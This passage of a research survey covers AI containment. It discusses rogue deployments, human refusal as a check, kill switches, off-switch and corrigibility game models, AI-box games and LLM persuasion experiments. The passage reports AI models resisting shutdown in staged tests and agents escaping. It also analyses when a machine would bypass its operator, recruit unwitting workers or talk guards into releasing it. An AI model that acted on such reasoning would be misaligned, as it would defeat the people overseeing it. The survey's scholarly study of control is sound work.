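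For an operator, full self-sufficiency is a very late milestone. A system that only had to run one data centre for five years would need electricity, spare parts and a person or machine to fit them, but not a quartz mine. Cotra herself expects weaker milestones to matter more for policy, and she thinks an AI might take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

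### A few willing people

A system that needs human labour needs only some of the people who could do the work, so refusal stops it only if too few agree. If it needs 1,000 people and ten million could do the work, more than 99.99% of them have to refuse to stop it. If just one in a thousand is willing, the system has 10,000 people to choose from.

Containment reduces *N*, the number of people who could give in. If only three technicians can enter the server room, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is about 0.3% if they decide independently. It is higher if the system can win any of them over. Even so, the smaller *N* is a reason to guard the door to a small building rather than rely on everyone outside it to refuse.

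People might help a contained AI for ordinary reasons. If it has access to money, it could pay them. A contractor who takes work through a website may never learn who the client is, and a routine job like replacing a fan would not reveal it. The argument that workers would refuse to keep a dangerous AI running depends on their knowing that they are doing so, and many would not know.

Cotra and Lee discuss a scenario in which people wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI tells them what to do with their hands. The people would not need expertise because the AI would supply it. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything that people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He doubts that a few thousand people could be enough, and thinks the total would run to tens of millions, because the work is spread so widely. Someone has to be at a particular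 mine in Chile or climb a particular telephone pole, and even if a machine does 99% of the job, a person still has to be there for the rest.

If Lee is right about that number, refusing to work would still have some effect, because even a modest strike would leave gaps in many places. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of volunteers or people acting under threat could be enough for a takeover.

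### Automation and the loss of refusal

Companies are already trying to reduce the number of people they need, because automation is cheaper or because they cannot find enough trained staff. Cotra expects chip makers and AI developers to race to automate their own operations once AI can do the work, and expects regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks to delay them by at most a couple of years. Lee expects most progress to come from specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. On either view, each step removes some people who could have refused to help an AI escape.

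Governments have also long depended on workers who can refuse. A ruler who wants to overturn an election needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd and officials who will sign unlawful orders. If enough of them decline, the attempt fails, and a ruler who foresees this may not try. Machines that carry out those orders would remove that check. The danger then comes from whoever controls the machines, which could equally be a misaligned AI or a person with an obedient one.

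Soldiers are in a similar position to the workers who keep an AI running, but soldiers usually know what they are being asked to do, because they can see the crowd they are ordered to shoot. A worker at a power station sees only a meter. Automating the army would therefore remove a check that has sometimes worked, while automating the power station would remove one that workers may never have had a practical chance to use. Keeping people in these jobs preserves the check only if they can tell when to refuse and can do so without cutting off a city's power.

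### What AI agents could do in early 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides the strongest evidence on whether existing AI could survive a determined attempt to stop it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then asked whether the agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and keep it going.

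It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) more specifically concludes that agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or made one withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. They did well at software tasks whose results are easy to check, and significantly worse at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent.

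Such a deployment would not have needed to recruit anyone. If it ran on the company's own servers, the usual staff would have powered, cooled and repaired it, believing they were looking after the company's products. METR's reassurance therefore depends on what happens after somebody notices the deployment and management makes shutting it down a priority. It assumes that operators would carry out the containment plan, and barely addresses the possibility that the company would hesitate.

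The assessment also had limits as outside scrutiny. Companies could withdraw without public notice before they approved the release of their information, and they could redact non-public details. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main findings. It stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the published report.

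METR expected its finding that agents could not survive a high-priority shutdown to become outdated quickly. It warned that rapidly advancing abilities would make more robust rogue deployments substantially more plausible in the coming months. The escape of OpenAI's agents that summer does not by itself show that they could have withstood a determined shutdown. METR's finding describes last winter's models, and it tentatively plans a similar assessment for late 2026.

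### Giving people a faster switch

If the slow forms of refusal are weak, one response is to make the fast one easier. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure an AI would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, production, and power generation and distribution. Some of these alone could be enough for it to survive in one region. He proposes that people keep physical control of a way to shut off the energy supply quickly. This switch should rely on physical constraints that even a superintelligence could not get round, so that people don't have to outwit the AI to stop it.

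A switch of this kind would have to be out of reach of the network, or the AI might disable it. It would also need people nearby who were willing to use it. The problem of the reluctant technician would therefore move from the server room to the power station, where the stakes are much higher whether or not the switch is used. Gruetzemacher reserves the shutdown of power and production for the most severe incidents and accepts that it could do catastrophic damage. He warns that losing the power infrastructure could directly affect life-support equipment for billions of people.

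He suggests reducing that damage in advance by making food and medicine supplies more resilient and adding spare capacity to the power system. Officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the harm would be manageable. This is among the few proposals that address why a sensible person might refuse to carry out the containment plan, rather than assuming she will obey. But the spare power would have to go to hospitals rather than data centres, which are already hard to switch off because they have backup supplies.

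Gruetzemacher points out that even after a power cut, officials would have to remove any dormant copies of the system from other devices before relaxing the emergency measures. Meanwhile, the public would go without power, and the system might argue for being switched back on if it could still communicate with anyone.

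## Formal models of an operator who disagrees with the machine

Researchers have built small mathematical models to work out when a machine would have reason to disable its off switch and when it would have reason to accept an order to stop. The models omit almost every detail of a real server room, but they show what a machine would have to believe to give weight to an operator's "no".

### Why a machine might resist

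The usual argument for expecting an AI to resist shutdown rests on its goals, not on a fear of death. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any efficient system with a goal would try to avoid being shut down, because a disabled system makes no further progress towards almost any goal. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts, Bostrom later restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that systems with very different final goals would pursue the same few intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which cannot fetch it if somebody switches it off on the way. Russell expects machines to protect themselves "given more or less any definite objective". Conitzer quotes this line in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* and warns that the words "more or less" matter.

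Recent philosophical work questions how much the argument proves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals and harm another. If a robot wants both to fetch coffee and to respect its owner's wishes, blocking the switch helps with the first goal and harms the second. Nobody can predict what it will do without knowing its goals and how much each one counts. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis, both informal and mathematical. He concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the claim that power-seeking AI poses a significant existential risk.

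In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis that they will, but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This exception matters for containment because an uncontained superintelligence might well have such a chance.

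Experiments also provide some evidence. Conitzer cites a study of game-playing agents that learn by seeking out what is new to them. Death only sent them back to the start of the game, but they avoided it because they already knew the start too well. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), its published report on testing the model, states that in staged scenarios the model sometimes acted against people it believed were about to shut it down. Findings like these show that resistance can occur, which is enough reason for a developer to plan for it, but they do not show that nearly every goal would lead to it.

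*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a strong version of the argument, in which a human's power to override an agent is a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal. But it acknowledges that this assumes the agent treats its goal as settled. The off-switch game shows what can change when the agent is unsure what its goal should be.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that wants only what is best for its operator but does not know exactly what that is. It is considering some action whose value to her is *U*, and it has three possible moves:

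- It can act at once, bypassing her, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell her what it proposes and wait. If she permits the action, the result is *U*, and if she switches the robot off, the result is 0.

The operator knows *U*, but she cannot simply write her preferences down for the robot. The robot has only a set of probabilities.

Suppose that the AI in the technician's server room schedules the night's computing. It is considering running the payroll last, which would free the machines for other work. The change is worth +10 to the company if the accountants can wait until morning for the payroll, and −10 if they can't. The AI puts the chance that they can wait at 0.6. If it acts at once, it expects

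0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

The technician knows what the accountants need. If she never makes a mistake, she permits the change when it is worth +10 and forbids it when it is worth −10, so waiting for her is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

An AI that wants a good result for the company asks the operator. It has no reason to disable the switch, because she will use it only when the AI's action would do harm.

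The same reasoning works for any set of probabilities. Acting is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the robot thinks possible, and switching off is worth 0. Without the operator, the best the robot can expect is therefore max(E[*U*], 0). With a perfect operator, each case yields the larger of *U* and 0, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average cannot be less than E[*U*] or 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

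Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by learning something for free. From the operator's answer, the robot learns only whether *U* is above or below zero. If something unrelated to *U* triggered the switch, such as a lightning strike on the power line, the robot would learn nothing about *U* and would have no reason to leave itself exposed to that.

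### Operators who make mistakes

Now suppose that the technician gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right. She permits a good change with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*.

If the operator errs one time in ten (*e* = 0.1), waiting is worth 5, compared with 2 for acting. At *e* = 0.4 the two are equal, and above that the AI does better by acting without her.

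The technician error rate that the AI will tolerate depends on how confident it is in the change. If it assigns probability *p* to the change being good, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, where *e* is the technician's error rate. When *p* is above one half, waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the probability the AI assigns to the change being bad.

| AI's probability that the change is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect operator | Error rate above which the AI prefers to act |
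|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, the AI is certain that *U* is +10. It loses nothing by waiting for a perfect operator, who would say yes anyway, but waiting for one who might say no by mistake makes the expected result worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is sure of its operator's preferences should wait only if she is fully rational. Sometimes that is the right result, as in one of their examples, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch.

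The kind of mistake the technician makes also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the operator's error rate differ between good and bad actions. If the technician wrongly forbids a good change with probability *a* and wrongly permits a bad one with probability *b*, waiting is worth 6(1 − *a*) − 4*b*. A careless technician who permits everything (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) makes waiting worth 2, the same as acting. One who forbids everything makes it worth 0, and the AI then prefers to bypass her. Even if she never permits a bad change, the AI prefers to act once she forbids more than two thirds of the good ones. Without her, the AI would act, so she can make the result worse only by forbidding a good change.

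Telling gatekeepers to refuse every request for release makes them harder to persuade, but it also means the machine can't learn from their refusals whether release would be good or bad. In the off-switch game, a machine that expects release to be good on balance would have no reason to defer to such a gatekeeper. A developer who adopts the rule therefore has to rely on the containment itself to keep the machine in.

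### What deference depends on

In this model, an operator who disagrees with the machine can change its course only if the machine is unsure what she wants and expects her judgement to be better than its own. The off switch is most useful when the machine is confidently wrong, but that is also when the machine has the least reason to let her use it. The machine's choice depends on how often it believes operators make mistakes, while how often real operators do so has to be measured by experiment.

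Developers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine with exaggerated uncertainty is more willing to wait but produces less value for its owner, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A company under commercial pressure would have reason to remove the extra uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the operator in their model is the machine's only source of information about *U*. A machine that could learn about *U* elsewhere might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and only then decide whether to act.

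Asking also takes up the operator's attention. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) subtracts one penalty when the AI asks and another when the human looks into the request. In the payroll example, asking a perfect technician gains 4, so the AI does better to go ahead without asking if the two penalties total more than 4. At 0.9 confidence, a total of just over 1 is enough. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice over many steps, with an AI that learns from rewards to ask when the risk is high and to act by itself when it is safe. This is closer to how companies use AI agents, but the AI's willingness to ask now depends on whether the rewards during training reflected the real risks.

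All these models also assume that the machine shares the operator's goals. The people who build a contained system may not be at all sure that it does, and how well the operator judges her own interests would not matter to a machine with other goals.

### Machines with mistaken beliefs

Even a machine whose goal is to serve its operator may have a poor model of her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a human wants from a series of orders, each of which it can follow or disobey. If the human sometimes gives orders that do not suit her own preferences, a robot with a correct model does better on average by acting on its best estimate of what she wants, which sometimes requires disobeying, than by always obeying. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows her orders only when they are the best option.

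The advantage depends on the model being right. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot's model left out some of the features that mattered to the human. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. Suppose the scheduling AI's model covers speed and electricity costs but not the accountants' deadlines. When the technician insists on running the payroll first, her order looks like a mistake because nothing in the model could explain it. In simulations where the model included irrelevant features as well as the right ones, the robot erred towards obedience and still did better than a blindly obedient one.

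Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys a fixed number of early orders (ten in their simulations) while checking whether its model can explain them. If too many look like mistakes, the robot concludes that its model is probably incomplete and keeps obeying. The researchers eventually want robots to decide intelligently when to follow orders, but to err on the side of obedience until then.

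*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a mistake that the machine cannot notice. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has swapped a plus and a minus sign, so the robot values the −50 outcome at +54.

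The faulty robot is still uncertain, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends, about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the human says about her preferences can change its choice, and an order to shut down fails for the same reason. The fault causes the disaster in 5% of runs, an average loss of 2.5 per run. No run can have a payoff above 2, so the robot is not worth using, whatever orders she gives.

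Carey then gives the robot a hard-coded rule to shut down on command, whatever it believes. The human can now order the safe action first, then a shutdown if the robot disobeys. Sound robots score 1, faulty ones stop at 0, and the average is 0.9. But if a faulty robot can bypass the point where the command takes effect, it does, and the expected loss returns.

He argues that a shutdown button is meant for when other assurances have failed, so it should depend on as few of them as possible. Developers might verify one small module, but they are unlikely to get every part of a machine's beliefs and goals right. The technician's circuit breaker fits this argument well because it works whatever the software believes, provided that the system has not stopped her from reaching it or wanting to use it.

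### Two parties with different information

In the original game, the operator knows everything relevant that the machine knows. But a contained system may have read millions of lines of code that no one in the building has looked at. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared goal and the perfectly rational human, but gives each side some information that the other lacks.

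In their example, an AI has obtained some code to delete files from a user's computer. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
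| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, she faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and refuses. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and agrees. The action goes ahead only in the two combinations in the bottom row, so the average over all four is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She gives the same answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So a machine with the same goals as a perfectly rational operator would still sometimes bypass her. In this example, the worst that legacy code can do is fail harmlessly, which has a value of −1. But the same result can hold when the stakes are large, and the values in the table may omit things the user cares about, such as being asked.

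The AI can always wait for the human without loss if she knows everything it knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found that informing the operator better can make the AI less willing to wait. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the user can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the best plan has the AI ask about only one of the two types of code. That plan gets better results than any plan available when she sees only the first digit.

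More communication can likewise make the AI defer more or less often. If the AI can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her. But when the channel is limited, allowing one more possible message can turn an AI that always waits into one that hardly ever does. This complicates the case for narrow channels, because allowing only a few yes/no answers may protect a guard from manipulation but also stops an honest machine from explaining what she would need to know to judge its request. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such reversals would occur in practice.

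### Deference without agreement

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the term to this field, seeks something more robust than a machine that defers because it expects the operator to be right. A corrigible system must let its programmers correct it or switch it off, and preferably help them do so. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure breaks, the system should repair it or at least report the failure. It must also preserve the programmers' control over any new systems it builds.

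"Corrigibility" questions whether uncertainty about goals would be enough to make a system accept correction. A system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and unsure only about what satisfies them, might experiment to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Their objections would give it information about what satisfies them, but would not correct the mistaken instruction to maximise satisfaction. Penalties for deception would not help much either, because a system that still had a motive to mislead its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalties did not cover.

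Soares and colleagues studied the simplest case, a machine with a shutdown button. They wanted a formula for its goals that would make it

1. shut down when somebody presses the button
2. not try to prevent the press
3. not try to bring the press about
4. build other machines only if these obey the button too
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The second and third conditions are already difficult to satisfy together. Suppose the machine expects a utility of 8 from continuing its work. If a shutdown is worth only 3 to it, it has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if a shutdown is worth 12, it has a reason to alarm them into pressing it.

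Utility indifference, an idea developed by Stuart Armstrong, sets the two values equal. Let *U*ₙ be the machine's normal goal and *U*ₛ a goal that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the machine receives *U*ₙ. If somebody does, it receives *U*ₛ plus a correction that depends on its earlier action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*].

If the machine's expected utility is 8 from carrying on and 3 from shutting down, adding a correction of 5 to the shutdown case makes it 8 either way. The machine then won't give up any utility to prevent or cause the button press, and it does shut down when the button is pressed. This doesn't require the operator to be right, or the machine to believe that the operator is right.

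The proposal fails in two ways. The first is that, until someone presses the button, the machine behaves as though no one ever will, so it won't give up anything, however small, to keep the button effective. If it were writing software to control construction cranes, and a version that obeyed the shutdown command took slightly longer to write, it would write one that ignored the command, and pressing the button would stop the machine but not the cranes.

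The machine also has a reason to arrange for the button to be pressed after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the machine if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the machine only watches, its expected value is 5. But it can instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and the correction gives the machine the same value when the arm presses the button. The plan is therefore worth 10 to the machine, so it builds the arm. The arm is harmless, but a machine that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after a disappointment so that people would press it.

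Carey found a related weakness in a simple version of indifference. The robot lets the human shut it down if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but it avoids the button if doing so brings even a trivial benefit, for example because the button's parts are useful for something else.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues concluded that no known proposal met all five conditions. They also noted that "shut down" is hard to define for a system halfway through constructing a building, since stopping the machinery at once might endanger people nearby. Later work has tried to combine their aims with the games about uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI tries to satisfy human preferences that it must learn. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible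 Agents* (2025) adapts the game by Garber and colleagues and gives the machine separate goals, including one that penalises any first move that permanently removes future options. It proves that a small set of such goals is enough for corrigibility within that model. Whether developers can train a real system to have exactly those goals is a separate problem, and Carey's sign error shows how much can depend on getting them right.

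### A machine that wants to be switched off

Conitzer explores the opposite approach of making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second. He would place the AI inside two nested sandboxes, with a simple off switch between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an AI with abilities dangerous enough to worry its developers could also escape it and reach the switch. The AI would turn itself off if it could escape, and otherwise do its work. Unlike with an ordinary tripwire, it would have no motive to hide its abilities from its monitors.

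He lists many ways this could go wrong. The AI might shut itself down by destructive means, or first make large changes to the world to be sure of succeeding. The developers might overlook a dangerous ability that does not open the inner sandbox, such as manipulating the people it talks to.

The most familiar difficulty is that the people in charge may misjudge when to shut an AI down or be reluctant to give up its benefits. Conitzer's design is meant to rely less on them, since the AI presses the switch itself. But developers could respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the system, until the AI was too capable to contain and could no longer reach the switch.

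## Experiments on whether guards give way

In the off-switch models, the modeller chooses the operator's error rate. Measuring it in real people requires putting them in the guard's position or a similar one. Hobbyists have played games in which one person tries to talk another into releasing a pretend AI, and researchers have measured how far language models can change people's answers, opinions and donations. Both kinds of experiment bear on whether an operator would refuse the AI. Robotics researchers have also had people switch off a machine that pleads to stay on, which bears on whether an operator would carry out the containment plan.

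### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, devised the game to answer people who asked why developers couldn't just keep an AI isolated in a computer. One of them found it hard to imagine that any words could change a firm decision they had made in advance. Yudkowsky recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he offered to play the AI and pay this person $10 for keeping him in the box to the end, but the gatekeeper let him out. A second opponent knew about this result and still couldn't imagine giving way, even to a superhuman AI. This person bet $20 and also lost.

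Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the rules. The two players exchange text messages for two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking throughout. The gatekeeper loses only by knowingly and voluntarily declaring the AI free, so a slip or a trick doesn't count. The AI player may lie but may not use real bribes or threats. The gatekeeper may argue, be irrational or step out of character, and wins by holding out until time runs out. Neither player reveals what the other wrote.

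People later offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release him. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he played three more games, won the first and lost the next two. He then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

The AI-box game resembles a gatekeeper's job more closely than the other experiments in this section. The gatekeeper has one explicit duty, knows that the other player will try to undermine it, and needs no technical skill to perform it. Even so, three of the five people who played gatekeeper against Yudkowsky agreed to let the AI out.

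### How little five games establish

Three releases in five games is a rate of 60%, but so few games leave the true rate very uncertain. Suppose that each gatekeeper gives way with probability *p*. The chance of at least three releases in five games is then

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

Let *p* be the probability that a gatekeeper gives way in a single game. The probability of three or more releases in five games drops to 2.5% when *p* is about 0.15, and the probability of three or fewer drops to 2.5% when *p* is about 0.95. The exact 95% confidence interval for *p* therefore runs from about 15% to 95%, so Yudkowsky's results are consistent with gatekeepers who give way anywhere from about once in seven games to nearly always.

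Even this wide interval assumes that Yudkowsky fixed the number of games beforehand, but he stopped after two losses. It also doesn't apply to people who would never volunteer. He thought the players who offered large sums were curious rather than sincerely convinced that they could hold out against a superhuman AI. A developer choosing guards would presumably try to avoid people who want to see what happens if they give in.

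He won both of the cheap games but only one of the three expensive ones. Five games are too few to show whether people hold out better when giving way costs them more. If his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, they would have included both cheap ones 30% of the time (three of the ten possible arrangements).

The stakes were also unrealistic, whatever the sum of money, because the gatekeepers knew they were not releasing a dangerous machine. A reader raised this objection with Datawitch, who replied that the game is much easier for the gatekeeper than the real job would be. It lasts two hours instead of a career, the opponent is an ordinary person, and the AI can't leave without the gatekeeper's consent. Both points are fair, but nobody knows how far one offsets the other.

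Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret to stop readers from picking out one argument and insisting that they would have resisted it. But without a transcript, outsiders can't rule out that a gatekeeper took a bribe to report a loss, or gave in to make people take AI more seriously. One reader suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and publicly answer a few questions of this kind. Publishing the full log might change the game, since players who expect an audience would be more guarded and a gatekeeper would fear looking foolish.

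### Later games and the case for one release

Gatekeepers have won some later games and lost others. Datawitch was sure of winning as gatekeeper but released the AI after playing for about four hours against a housemate, with no money at stake. The two stayed in separate rooms, but a housemate knows far more about the gatekeeper than a stranger would. Several readers of Datawitch's account reported holding out as gatekeeper, one of them "with ease". Two other readers offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human player could get them to release an AI.

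In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports two games. He did not release the AI when he played the gatekeeper in the first, and his opponent released him when he played the AI in the second. Another forum member read the log of the second game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Tuxedage lost an earlier game and two later ones. He thinks that gatekeepers should win by default and calls the exceptions a "statistical anomaly".

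He also objected that Yudkowsky's rules let a gatekeeper leave every message unread and reply with a single letter, and he wrote stricter rules that forbid this. A real gatekeeper whose only task was to refuse could also ignore the messages, but a researcher who has to study what the system writes would need to read them.

Reports of these games probably overstate how often people give way, as one of Datawitch's readers pointed out, because a gatekeeper who wins as expected has little reason to write about it. Suppose gatekeepers hold out in 90 of 100 games. If every release becomes a forum post but only one refusal in ten does, readers see ten releases and nine refusals. More than half of the published games end in release, even though the true rate is 10%.

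Datawitch answers such doubts by saying that a single release is enough to make the point. Whatever happened in the other games, one genuine release does refute the claim Yudkowsky set out to test, that no words could ever move a person who had resolved not to be moved. But anyone who plans to use human guards needs to know how often they give way, and one release isn't enough to estimate that.

A low rate could still matter if the guard faces many attempts. If she gives way with probability *q* in each two-hour conversation, the chance that she does so at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. At *q* = 1% and four conversations a shift, this chance reaches 63% after 25 shifts. This assumes every conversation is equally risky. She might become harder to persuade with practice or easier to persuade as she tires, and the games are too short to show which.

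### How persuasive language models are

Researchers have tested the persuasiveness of real AI systems on far more people, though on easier tasks. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) cites some studies in which the models matched or beat human persuaders and others in which they fell short, and it attributes much of this variation to context.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online quiz in which 888 people each answered ten questions with two possible answers. Some answered alone, and others answered while chatting with a partner, either a person or Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners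 earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

Participants chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. These figures overstate the effect of persuasion, because some people would have got the question wrong anyway. People working alone were right 70.2% of the time, while those whom Claude tried to mislead were right 55.1% of the time and those whom a human tried to mislead, 62.4%. Claude's misleading arguments therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the human ones.

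In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, did not differ statistically significantly from human persuaders overall, although it was still better at misleading people. This comparison is weaker because Liu and colleagues had to use the humans from their first experiment.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

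| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About eight hours of paid research on the issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |

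In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. After talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, they gave about 7 pence more than the comparison group. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, they gave about 21 pence more.

### Why a guard is a harder case

None of the people in these experiments was guarding anything. A quiz taker has good reason to listen to a partner who may know the answer, and half of the advice was honest. Someone who changes their mind about a policy breaks no promise, and a donor gives at most a pound to a good cause. A gatekeeper who opens a port breaks an explicit rule and may lose her job. She can also refuse without rebutting the system's argument, whereas the participants had to choose an answer, a rating or a sum of money.

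An average change in opinion can't be converted into a probability of release either. A shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that 13 people in 100 moved from one end of the scale to the other while the rest didn't move. Small changes in everyone's opinion might never lead to a release, but even one guard who changes her mind completely could cause one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. About half of the opponents still didn't support the policy after talking to the AI, though they had no particular reason to resist persuasion.

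Their participants were also poor at noticing false statements. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the partner had lied or made things up. A guard who trusts her sense of when a system is lying may be just as mistaken, unless she can check its claims.

One result supports the narrow communication channels that Yampolskiy and others proposed for contained systems. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its advantage over the best group of debaters, who had practised against it and reviewed their own transcripts. It still changed people's opinions by nearly ten points, about as much as those debaters did. Limiting message length and speed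 might therefore make an AI no more persuasive to a guard than a very good human persuader. The experiment did not test far tighter limits, such as allowing only yes/no answers.

### Resistance and second thoughts

People became harder for the AI to persuade as the quiz went on. At the first question, Claude was about 13 points more successful than the human persuaders, and its success fell by about one point with each further question. It would still have been about four points ahead at the tenth. The human persuaders' success did not change. DeepSeek v3's success fell at a similar rate, by 0.8 points per question.

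Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation after the fact, so their evidence for it is more tentative. Claude became less persuasive when it argued for wrong answers, but not measurably when it argued for right ones. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A similar experience with a human partner made almost no difference. Apparently, people who caught the AI giving bad advice trusted it less on later questions.

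A guard can learn this lesson only if she notices when the system is wrong. The quiz takers knew some of the answers themselves and heard bad advice about half the time. A technician who has received hundreds of sound maintenance requests from a contained AI has learned to trust it, and if she can't check its work, she may learn nothing from a bad request. Developers could include requests they know to be false in a guard's training, so that she sees some before the AI sends one. Neither experiment trained people to resist, so it is unknown how much this would help.

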